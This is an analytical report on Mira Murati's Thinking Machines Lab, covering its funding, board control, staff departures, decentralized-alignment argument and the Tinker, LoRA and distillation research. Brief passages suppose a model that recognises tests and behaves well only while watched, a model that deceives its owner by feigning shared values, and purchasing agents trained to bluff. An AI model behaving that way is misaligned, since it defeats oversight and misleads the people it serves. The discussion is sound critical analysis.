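# Thinking Machines Lab: Mira Murati's AI company, its research and its approach to safety

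## The company: founding, money, control and departures

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, with about 100 employees. Mira Murati, previously chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched it in February 2025 with John Schulman and other former OpenAI staff. It sells Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing AI models to their own needs, and publishes research on its blog, Connectionism. Since July 2026 it has also released its own models, the Inkling family. According to its announcement of the first model, *Inkling* (2026), the company trained it from scratch and made its full weights available for people to adapt.

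Understanding much about the company requires knowing what weights are. A modern AI model is a very long calculation. It turns text, images or sound into numbers, combines them with other numbers stored in the model, called weights, and ends with a prediction, such as the next word of a reply. Inkling has 975 billion weights. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights determine what the model can do, how it writes and which requests it refuses.

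Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data or rewards, which changes its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts, and someone else might use the same technique to remove the model's refusals. When a developer keeps its weights private, users have to send their requests to the developer's servers, where staff can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, though the training data and code may still be private. The developer cannot take the weights back after release, so it has to make its most important safety decisions beforehand, and it matters a good deal who inside the company makes them.

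### Founding

Murati announced her departure from OpenAI in September 2024, writing that she wanted time for her own exploration. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* lists six founders of her next company: Murati (chief executive), Barret Zoph (chief technology officer), John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. All six had worked at OpenAI.

Zoph had been OpenAI's vice president for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and joined the new company after a short time at Anthropic, a rival lab. Metz and Tulloch had both been on OpenAI's technical staff, and Tulloch had earlier spent years at Meta.

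Weng's background was the most relevant to safety. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and first worked on Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube. After GPT-4's release she built OpenAI's Safety Systems team from scratch, and it had more than 80 members when she left, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), a Chinese profile. She became vice president of research and safety in August 2024 and resigned three months later.

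By its launch the company had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, the French lab Mistral and other competitors. Two more OpenAI veterans, Bob McGrew and Alec Radford, became advisers.

### Money

In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street took part. Seed rounds usually bring in a few million dollars, and Thinking Machines Lab did not yet have a product on sale. 爱范儿 described the sum as a record for a seed round at the time.

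Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion seed round may well still be the record. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised a $1.2 billion seed round for a startup named Discovery Loop, according to Financial Times reporting collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That round was much smaller, but another company could have raised a larger one in between.

The usual figure for the company's value in that round is $12 billion, and Fortune's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026) still used it a year later. A pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of a company before the new cash arrives, and a post-money valuation includes that cash. If $12 billion was the post-money figure, the pre-money figure was $10 billion and the new investors received about a sixth of the company. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) conflicts with this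 account. It gives a pre-money valuation of $8 billion, which would put the post-money figure at $10 billion and the investors' share at a fifth.

Another investor was the government of Albania, Murati's native country, which had to amend its 2025 state budget to put in $10 million. At a $12 billion valuation, that buys roughly 0.08% of the company.

Nvidia's involvement is much larger. In March 2026 it invested a further undisclosed sum, and the two companies signed a multi-year agreement to deploy one gigawatt of computing capacity based on Vera Rubin, a generation of Nvidia's AI hardware. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a very large amount of computing for a company of 100 people. Nvidia is now both a shareholder and a critical supplier, and some of the money it invests can come back to it as hardware sales.

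The company has been trying to raise a second large round since at least November 2025. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, it was reportedly seeking $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation at that time. Those talks later collapsed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. That news brief is machine-generated and so a weak source on its own, but the collapse is plausible because talks later resumed at a lower valuation.

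New negotiations became public on 3 September 2026. The Information first reported, in *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*, that the company was seeking $1 billion or more at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The outlet then changed the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, but most other coverage had already copied the smaller number, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. According to the updated version, Accel, an investor since the seed round, was in talks to lead the raise, and Nvidia would supply about half the money. The information came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. The firm was in a good position to know, but it also owns shares in the company, and their paper value rises with the valuation.

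On those terms, the $5 billion of new money would buy about 11% of the company ($5 billion out of $45 billion). Nvidia's half would buy between 5% and 6%, on top of what it already owns.

The round does not appear to have closed. DoNews reported that the company announced the start of a $5 billion raise on 5 November 2026, at an asking price of $40 billion pre-money. Human reporters were more cautious the next day. 孙 (2026) described the valuation as leaked in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, and Стаценко wrote in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the company was preparing to raise the money. No closing seems to have become public by early December, so the final price, Nvidia's share and any new board seats remain unknown.

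### Control

Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to some benefit to society. The details depend on the state of incorporation, but Delaware's statute, the usual one for American startups, is a fair guide.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in the charter. At least every two years they must send shareholders a statement on how the company has promoted that benefit. They need not rank the benefit above profit, publish the statement or let an outsider check it. If a private company neglects its purpose, members of the public cannot sue. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can, so Albania, which owns 0.08%, could not sue alone. Courts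 will accept any informed and disinterested decision by the directors that a person of sound judgment might approve.

So the company's legal form protects directors if they delay a profitable product on safety grounds, but it will rarely force them to. Whether they do depends mostly on who the directors are and how they vote.

Under the reported terms of the seed round, Murati has an unusual deciding vote on the board, weighted so that she always has a majority. For example, if the board had five members, and Murati had five votes while the others had one each, a motion that only she supported would pass by 5 to 4, and a motion that only she opposed would fail by the same margin. (The board size and exact weighting are assumptions.) A chair's ordinary casting vote is much weaker, because it counts only when the others tie.

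The founders' shares add a second layer. Each carries 100 times the votes of a regular share. Imagine 100 million shares, of which founders own 20 million and everyone else 80 million:

- Founders' votes: 20 million × 100 = 2,000 million
- Other votes: 80 million × 1 = 80 million
- Founders' portion of the vote: 2,000 ÷ 2,080, or about 96%, from 20% of the shares

If the company then raised $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation by selling another 12.5 million regular shares, the founders' share of the votes would fall by only about half a percentage point. Holders of shares with 100 votes each keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than 1/101 of all shares, a little under 1%. New investors can negotiate other protections, such as a veto over a sale of the company, but they cannot outvote the founders just by buying more regular shares.

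This matters because shareholders normally elect the board. Some companies convert special shares into regular ones when the holder leaves, but it is unclear from the reported terms whether Thinking Machines Lab does. If it doesn't, founders who now work for its competitors still hold some of the most powerful votes in the company.

Murati can hold back a model for safety reasons even if investors are impatient to see it released. She can also release one over the objections of every other director, because they cannot outvote her.

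### Departures and arrivals

Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave, going to Meta in October 2025. Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Business Insider's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab quietly hired a legendary coder*.

A bigger loss came in January 2026, when Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, returned to OpenAI within days of each other. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) treated the moves as part of a wider struggle for AI talent. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* counted five departures in a week, four of them to OpenAI. The company was then trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and the departures reportedly unsettled investors.

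Accounts of Zoph's exit differ. The Decoder reported that the company fired him, while Business Insider wrote that he and the two others "abruptly jumped ship", which implies that he chose to leave. Both could be partly true, since an employer can fire someone who already has another job lined up. Neither outlet described his exit as a dispute over safety.

The departures extended well beyond the co-founders. Business Insider (2026) counted from LinkedIn profiles that 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left by May 2026. They went to Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other employers. Large pay offers were one reason. Another was probably that early employees were then gaining full ownership of their first portion of shares, for which startups commonly make new staff wait a year.

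Meta alone hired seven founding members, according to a Business Insider count cited in 4o4 AI's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*. The same summary cites a TechCrunch review of LinkedIn profiles, which found that Thinking Machines Lab had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer. The most senior is Soumith Chintala, who spent 11 years at Meta and co-founded PyTorch, the open-source software used in much of the world's AI research. He replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. Weiyao Wang came after eight years at Meta, where he worked on systems that interpret images and other kinds of input. Neal Wu, who won three gold medals in programming olympiads and was a founding member of the AI coding company Cognition, also joined. Counting only departures therefore overstates how much expertise the company has lost, though the new hires do not share the founding team's history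 of working together.

Weng left in late July 2026, less than two weeks after the release of Inkling. She told colleagues that her health could no longer bear the workload. She sent her letter on 27 July and her last day was 28 July, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) dates the announcement to 28 July. By 29 July OpenAI had confirmed that she was rejoining the company to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

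Weng had written that she did not want to be a co-founder in her next job, and her return to a large employer in a research post with narrower duties is consistent with that. The speed of the move still drew comment, and Axios took it as another sign that founders of AI companies give up earlier than founders used to. Murati said publicly that she was glad Weng had put her health first.

As of December 2026, two of the six co-founders remain at the company, Murati as chief executive and Schulman as chief scientist. Tulloch went to Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Weng went to OpenAI.

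None of the four appears to have publicly linked their departure to safety concerns. That is only modest evidence that they had none, since people who leave a startup often still own shares in it and have little to gain from criticising it. When Weng left, the company lost the co-founder who had previously built a large safety team. It is harder to judge how much safety work it lost, because according to 虎嗅网 her research interests at Thinking Machines Lab had already shifted towards how models reason and how they might improve themselves.

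## What the company says AI should be, and what it promised on safety

When Thinking Machines Lab launched in February 2025, it published a short statement of purpose. The company argued that scientific understanding of advanced AI lagged behind what the systems could do, that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train them, and that users found them hard to adapt to their own needs and values. It planned to build models as capable as the best, publish its research often, and emphasize AI that works with people rather than only AI that works alone.

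It also made three commitments on safety:

- to prevent misuse of its released models while maximizing users' freedom
- to share with the industry its best practices and recipes for building safe AI systems
- to speed up outside research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values people intend, by sharing code, datasets and model specs (documents that say how a model should behave)

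The third promise is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the company has published a dataset or a model spec. The first is much harder to check because its two halves conflict. A user who is free to retrain a model in any way can also misuse it, and the company did not say which half takes priority. It also set no deadline, measurable threshold or outside auditor for any of the three promises.

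The commitments rely on the company's prediction that current methods, such as monitoring after release and red-teaming (testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm), provide insights "that will extend to future, more capable systems". This is a fairly modest claim, since insights can carry over even if the methods themselves stop being enough, but it could still prove wrong. A more capable model might recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. The company also cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

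In WIRED's *Mira Murati Wants Her AI to ‘Keep Humans in the Loop’*, from May 2026, Murati predicted that superintelligent machines would arrive at some point. She does not reject very powerful AI, but she disagrees with other laboratories about what people should be doing when it arrives.

### The argument for decentralized alignment

Thinking Machines Lab made its full case for what AI should be in a July 2026 essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay criticizes AI that a handful of companies train and then freeze, so it learns little from the people who use it.

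A chef working on a recipe or a shopkeeper adjusting prices relies on know-how that outsiders cannot easily read and that changes with each day's feedback. The company takes this idea from Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among its people. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. The company reasons that if Hayek and Polanyi are right, a central AI would lack this knowledge just as a central planner does, however intelligent the AI was. The company therefore argues that AI should be as widely distributed as the knowledge, with each organization adapting its own.

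The company allows for exceptions. It says AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, because the goal is fixed and easy to state and the AI has all the relevant information.

The comparison with central planning has a weakness that published responses do not seem to mention. Hayek's planners could not be in every shop, but a single company's model can run in millions of workplaces at once and read each one's current documents. It can therefore use a lot of local knowledge without being trained locally. Thinking Machines' case is strongest for know-how that nobody has written down, because the model cannot read it.

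Thinking Machines Lab then turns to values, which, like knowledge, are held by individuals and differ from person to person. Yet a few laboratories now decide the values of most AI. The company describes a loop in which each laboratory uses its last flagship model to generate the next one's training data and score its answers. Each generation inherits the traits of the one before, and every user gets the resulting character. The company adds that any single place where values are set, "however well run, becomes a locus of power to be captured".

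The essay cites Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) to explain why capture would be so dangerous. Governments and companies currently depend on people's work, so they have a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do all work to remove the economy's need for ordinary people. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarises the effect as a weaker incentive to invest in people. Whoever controls the AI could then ignore everyone else. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a startup whose team has since moved to Thinking Machines Lab, so the essay's main authority on concentrated power now has close ties to the company.

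Thinking Machines Lab argues that users' values have to go into a model's weights, which means fine-tuning the model rather than prompting it. A prompt is a set of written instructions that leaves the weights unchanged. The company says prompts alter surface features while deeper habits remain. It also argues that a model whose core behaviour did change readily with prompts would be unsafe, because an attacker could write prompts too.

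The company relies for this on *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, which proposes that each person should have a model trained to emulate their own values and preferences. Gwern explains that a prompt mostly helps a model find an answer it has already learned, and teaches it little that is new. That is why, in Gwern's experience, pasting 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of someone's writing into a chatbot does not make it write like them. Prompts are open to attack for a related reason, which is that a general chatbot serves anyone, for any purpose, and has no firm way to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's text. Gwern gives the example of hackers who gained access to Instagram accounts simply by asking Meta's AI for it.

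These are good reasons to suspect that prompts have limits, but they don't come from measurements comparing prompting with fine-tuning, and Gwern's confidence rating for the essay is only "possible".

Together, these steps lead to what the company calls decentralized alignment. Many AIs, each shaped by its users, would together carry human values, so no single model would have to get those values right for everyone. The AIs would disagree, compete and learn from one another.

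### Interaction models

If human judgment is to shape AI continuously, people need a good way to convey it. The company considers typing into a text box and waiting a long time too limited. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* previewed the company's technical answer, a model that takes in audio, video and text, and produces speech and text, without waiting for turns.

An ordinary chatbot doesn't start replying until the user has finished, and it takes in nothing new while it replies. Most voice products hide this with a separate, simpler program that listens for pauses and guesses when the speaker is done. These products can't interrupt a speaker who makes a mistake. If a user asks one to count push-ups on camera, it will agree and then stay silent, because it won't speak again until it hears something.

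The company's model, TML-Interaction-Small, instead processes 200 milliseconds of input, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. Since silence and overlapping speech are part of the stream, the model can learn when to speak, and it can translate while someone is still talking. A second model works in the background on anything that needs longer reasoning or a web search. It receives the whole conversation and sends results back as they arrive, and the first model adds them to the conversation at a suitable moment.

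The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* compares the design with Moshi and Nemotron VoiceChat, earlier and smaller systems that also listen and speak at once. TML-Interaction-Small is much larger, with 276 billion weights, of which it uses 12 billion at a time. The company reported these results against voice models from OpenAI and Google:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
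|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying, in seconds (lower is better) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Following instructions through a spoken conversation | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| Answering spoken questions about video, % correct | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| Refusing harmful requests in text, % refused | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

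The model leads by a wide margin in timing and handling interruptions but has no lead in video questions. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, an outside review, also found that it led on interactivity but trailed OpenAI's strongest reasoning mode on intelligence. The review noted that the company had not disclosed its training data or methods.

The company generated spoken refusals so that the model would decline requests in natural speech, and used automated red-teaming to train the model for long conversations. But the refusal rate in the table comes from text requests, so it is a poor measure of how well the spoken refusals work.

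None of these tests measures whether people make better decisions with such a model than with an ordinary one, which is what the company cares about most. In its July essay, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that a laboratory cannot measure this alone and that each organization has to judge for itself. That is reasonable, but it leaves the central claim for interaction models without published evidence. The approach also no longer sets the company apart from the laboratories it criticises. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes OpenAI's GPT-Live, which also listens while speaking and passes harder problems to a second model.

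### Murati on checks and balances

Murati has a related worry about how AI companies make decisions, which she explained in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang on 4 June 2026. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, described the interview as her first major public appearance in 18 months.

Murati told Chang that leaders' character matters, but that people with good intentions still misjudge the consequences of their actions. According to the transcript in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she wanted checks and balances, and said governance "should not hinge on one person". *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026) reports that she meant the whole industry, not just her former employer.

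Murati had seen a structural check used at OpenAI, where the board had the power to fire the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman from that post and asked her to fill it temporarily. She told Chang that she stood by the feedback she had given the board, but that the board had no transition plan and OpenAI would quite likely have imploded if she had not stepped in.

Murati's remedy is to share knowledge and tools widely enough for people to judge AI for themselves, and she gave this as one reason for her company's more open approach. Openness helps outsiders find faults in a model but gives them no say over what the company builds or releases. Because Murati's vote is weighted, those decisions can depend on her alone.

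### Objections and replies

Few people have published detailed criticism of the July essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader thought it a watered-down echo of the writer Gwern, and another dismissed it as public relations. A third suspected that the company had chosen its name first and changed its ideology later to stand out. The founding statement counts against that suspicion, because it already stressed collaboration and customization in February 2025.

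Gwern, whose essay the company cites in support, raises a more serious challenge. He argues that economic pressure will push people out of the process however good the interface is, because a process can never run much faster than its slowest unavoidable step. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of them for human review. An AI that finishes the other nine hours instantly makes the job ten times faster, but no further improvement in the AI can speed it up. Removing the reviewer removes that limit. One programmer checking the work of 10 AI agents will therefore struggle to compete with 10,000 agents that nobody checks.

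The company replies that it doesn't oppose automation in itself. It says machines should do alone whatever they do reliably, and learn when to ask for help. Its products fit that reply, but also show how strong the pressure to automate is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) begins its description of the model's capabilities with "agentic coding and autoresearch", work that a model carries out largely by itself.

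Customization could even make workers easier to replace, though published critics do not seem to have made this point. When a firm fine-tunes a model on its best employees' work, it owns weights that contain some of their know-how. Thinking Machines would presumably answer that knowledge keeps changing, so the firm still needs the people who produce it. How well that protects workers depends on how quickly their knowledge goes out of date, which will differ greatly between a fashion designer and a claims handler.

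People could also use personal models to cause deliberate harm. In a Hacker News discussion of *Guardian Angels*, a commenter asked whether someone could train one to copy a successful scammer. This is possible, and Thinking Machines Lab accepts the general point. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs". The July essay offers little to prevent such harm beyond better tools and further research.

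Thinking Machines Lab gave a fuller reply on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because nobody can undo a release, the company widens access in stages and chooses the most open option the evidence supports. This can keep a dangerously capable model out of public hands, but it does much less to prevent ordinary fraud, which doesn't require exceptional capability.

Decentralized alignment also doesn't settle what happens if a model deceives its owner. Fine-tuning rewards outputs the owner approves of, and a model that shares the owner's values may produce the same outputs as one that only appears to share them. Gwern says personal models "cannot solve larger AI alignment problems" and offers them as one layer of defence among several. Gwern also calls such a model trustworthy by definition, because it shares its owner's goals. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian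 Angels* was unsure how that would work even with a benevolent model.

Having many AIs helps if they can catch one another's faults, which requires them to have different faults. But organizations rarely train a model from scratch. They usually customize one of a few existing models, so a hidden flaw in Inkling could survive in thousands of versions that look quite different. The published responses do not seem to raise this problem. Thinking Machines Lab points out, however, that open models let many people work on safety, so more people can look for such a flaw.

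The July essay's comparison of AI values with free markets is open to another objection, also without an obvious published source. Markets reward what buyers want, which can harm other people. If one firm's purchasing agent wins better prices by bluffing, its rivals have a reason to train theirs to bluff too, even if all the firms would prefer honest agents. Real markets have laws against fraud for this reason, but the essay proposes no equivalent for AI.

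OpenAI has since taken a different position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also favour competition as a guard against concentrated power, but combine it with shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Such rules would restrain a race between bad traits, but whoever writes and enforces them would hold some of the central power that Thinking Machines Lab fears. *The Intelligence Curse* itself treats technology as only part of the answer, and calls for more democratic institutions as AI grows stronger.

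Finally, the company sells what it recommends. Sacra's analyst report *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* describes free releases as a way to attract developers who will later pay for computing, support and customization. Thinking Machines Lab is open about this incentive and presents it as a virtue. It says it profits when customers build on what makes them distinctive, whereas a lab that offers everyone the same model profits by absorbing it. Rivals have their own commercial reasons to prefer a single central model, so self-interest doesn't settle who is right. But the claim that values must go into the weights deserves the most scrutiny, because customers who could get the same result from a prompt would have much less need to pay for fine-tuning.

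The plan also has supporters outside the company. In *Why one should not write Thinking Machines off just yet*, Sukhareva (2026) judged the first Inkling model weak and uncompetitive, but thought the strategy could be a turning point in how people build AI applications if Murati can carry it out. Her argument is economic, though, and customization could succeed as a business without making AI safer.

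## Tinker and the research behind it

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, its fine-tuning service, in private beta in October 2025. Researchers at Stanford and at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, were among the first users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company made Tinker generally available on 12 December, SiliconANGLE reported that day.

### How Tinker works

Large models are hard to fine-tune because they don't fit on one chip. A developer has to split the work over many GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, keep them exchanging results, and recover when one fails. Tinker takes over this part. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the introduction to the documentation, explains, the user writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to the company's machines. Four commands do most of the work:

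- `forward_backward` runs the user's data through the model, measures the error, and calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect that error. These results are the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust the weights.
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint, from which the user can later resume training.

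A law firm training a model on its contracts would send a batch of them, call the first two commands, and repeat this many times. Reinforcement learning also needs the third command. The model attempts a task, the user's program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Tinker's users choose the training data, how to measure error, which tests to run and when to stop. They can also download the weights they have trained and run them elsewhere. The company sets the prices and chooses the hardware and the list of models. It offers only LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning described below.

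Inkling joined the list in July 2026 and was available for fine-tuning on the day of its release, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini have since been added. A Thinking Machines Lab user guide also lists Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 from Alibaba and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot, both Chinese developers.

Tinker charges separately for reading text, generating it and training on it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists the price of generating a million tokens as $4.05 with Inkling, $1.20 with Inkling-Small and $1.00 with Inkling 2 Small. Reading a million tokens costs $1.00 with Inkling and $0.30 with the other two. LLM Reference (2026), a price-comparison site, listed Inkling 2 Mini at $0.50 per million generated tokens in late November.

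*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the price of training Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, as $0.44 per million tokens from 17 July. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each costs $4.40. Huynh judged Tinker cheap for occasional experiments and very large models, but two to four times as expensive as renting GPUs for small models. He was writing for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in that comparison.

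*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, is one of the more detailed accounts of Tinker in use. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, used Tinker to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Mantic rewarded the model for putting a higher probability on what actually happened, then tested it on questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. On the scale used, answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models Mantic compared it with.

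The fine-tuned model also made different mistakes from the general models. When Mantic looked for the best combination of models, the fine-tuned model and xAI's Grok 4 contributed most. This gives some support to Thinking Machines' argument for having many differently trained AIs, but the evidence covers a single tournament and comes from a customer's post on Thinking Machines' own website.

### LoRA

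A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every grid. LoRA leaves the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin B and A are, and α is a constant that scales the change. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so LoRA trains only 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. The product BA is as large as W and can alter every entry, but only in the limited patterns that such thin matrices can produce. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

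Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, because it must store gradients and other data for every weight. LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model, and about two-thirds of the calculations of full fine-tuning. Many customers can also share one copy of the original weights, each with their own small add-on. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explains that this lets Tinker run several customers' jobs on the same hardware.

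LoRA's savings would be of little use if it trained models poorly. Schulman and colleagues tested this in *LoRA Without Regret*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, using Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the weights, for each setup. This made the comparison fairer because LoRA works best at a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, a ratio the company cannot adequately explain.

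When the models learned from example answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind in three situations:

- **Too much data.** Once the add-on ran out of capacity, learning slowed down. This happened sooner at lower ranks.
- **Large batches.** LoRA sometimes lost more than full fine-tuning did when each adjustment drew on many examples at once, and raising the rank did not help.
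- **The wrong layers.** Many earlier users had applied LoRA only to a model's attention layers, which relate words to one another. It worked much better on the layers that hold most of the weights, even with the same number of trainable weights.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information the training provides. An example answer teaches the model something at every token, whereas reinforcement learning of the kind they used gives one score per attempt, worth about one bit. One run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides roughly 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to hold that information.

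Others have reproduced much of this. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same match on small datasets and the same tenfold difference in learning rate with a different Qwen3 model. The rank-1 result is less settled. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, shared a way to replicate it, and The Weekly Kaitchup's *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems* judged that it held "partially" for the model SmolLM 3.

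All the company's reinforcement learning tests used maths problems with answers that a program could check. They provide little evidence of how well a small add-on can capture an organization's values or its standards for good work, which are harder to score.

### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning a model on new material can erase abilities it already had. In *On-Policy Distillation*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, Kevin Lu and colleagues described a possible way to restore them.

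Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of another, the teacher. Usually the student learns to imitate answers the teacher has already generated, so it gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, which the teacher rarely makes. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, but a single score for each attempt doesn't show which step went wrong.

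On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The penalty for a token is:

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is log(50), or about 3.9. If both gave it the same probability, the penalty is zero. Training reduces the average penalty over the student's own outputs, which is called the reverse KL divergence.

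The company illustrated this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as simple arithmetic. The words that began each error in its reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received none, because it followed predictably from the earlier mistakes.

For a larger test, Lu and colleagues first trained a small Qwen3 model on 400,000 example prompts, which brought it to 60% on a set of competition maths problems. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from a trend line, they estimated that training it on more examples would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing for the same gain. The Qwen team had measured a similar saving directly. Its model reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after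 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with independently confirming the Qwen team's method.

People also quote a 50- to 100-fold saving in compute over reinforcement learning. That figure comes from an experiment whose teacher had already learned the task through reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

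The repair experiment is closer to what Tinker's customers want. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its own internal documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to restore what the model had lost. The prompts for this second stage were general chat requests unrelated to the documents.

| Stage | Questions about company documents, % correct | Following instructions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
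| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered most of the model's lost ability to follow instructions without reducing its knowledge of the documents. However, when the company used LoRA for the document stage, the model learned less and still forgot some of its earlier behaviour. LoRA is the only method Tinker offers, so a customer with a large archive may get worse results than those in the table.

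This matters for safety because models also learn in training to refuse dangerous requests. A customer could weaken those refusals by accident while teaching the model about insurance claims. Distilling from the original model might restore them, but the company measured instruction-following, not refusals. The method also copies the original model's flaws, and it does not protect against someone who removes the refusals on purpose.

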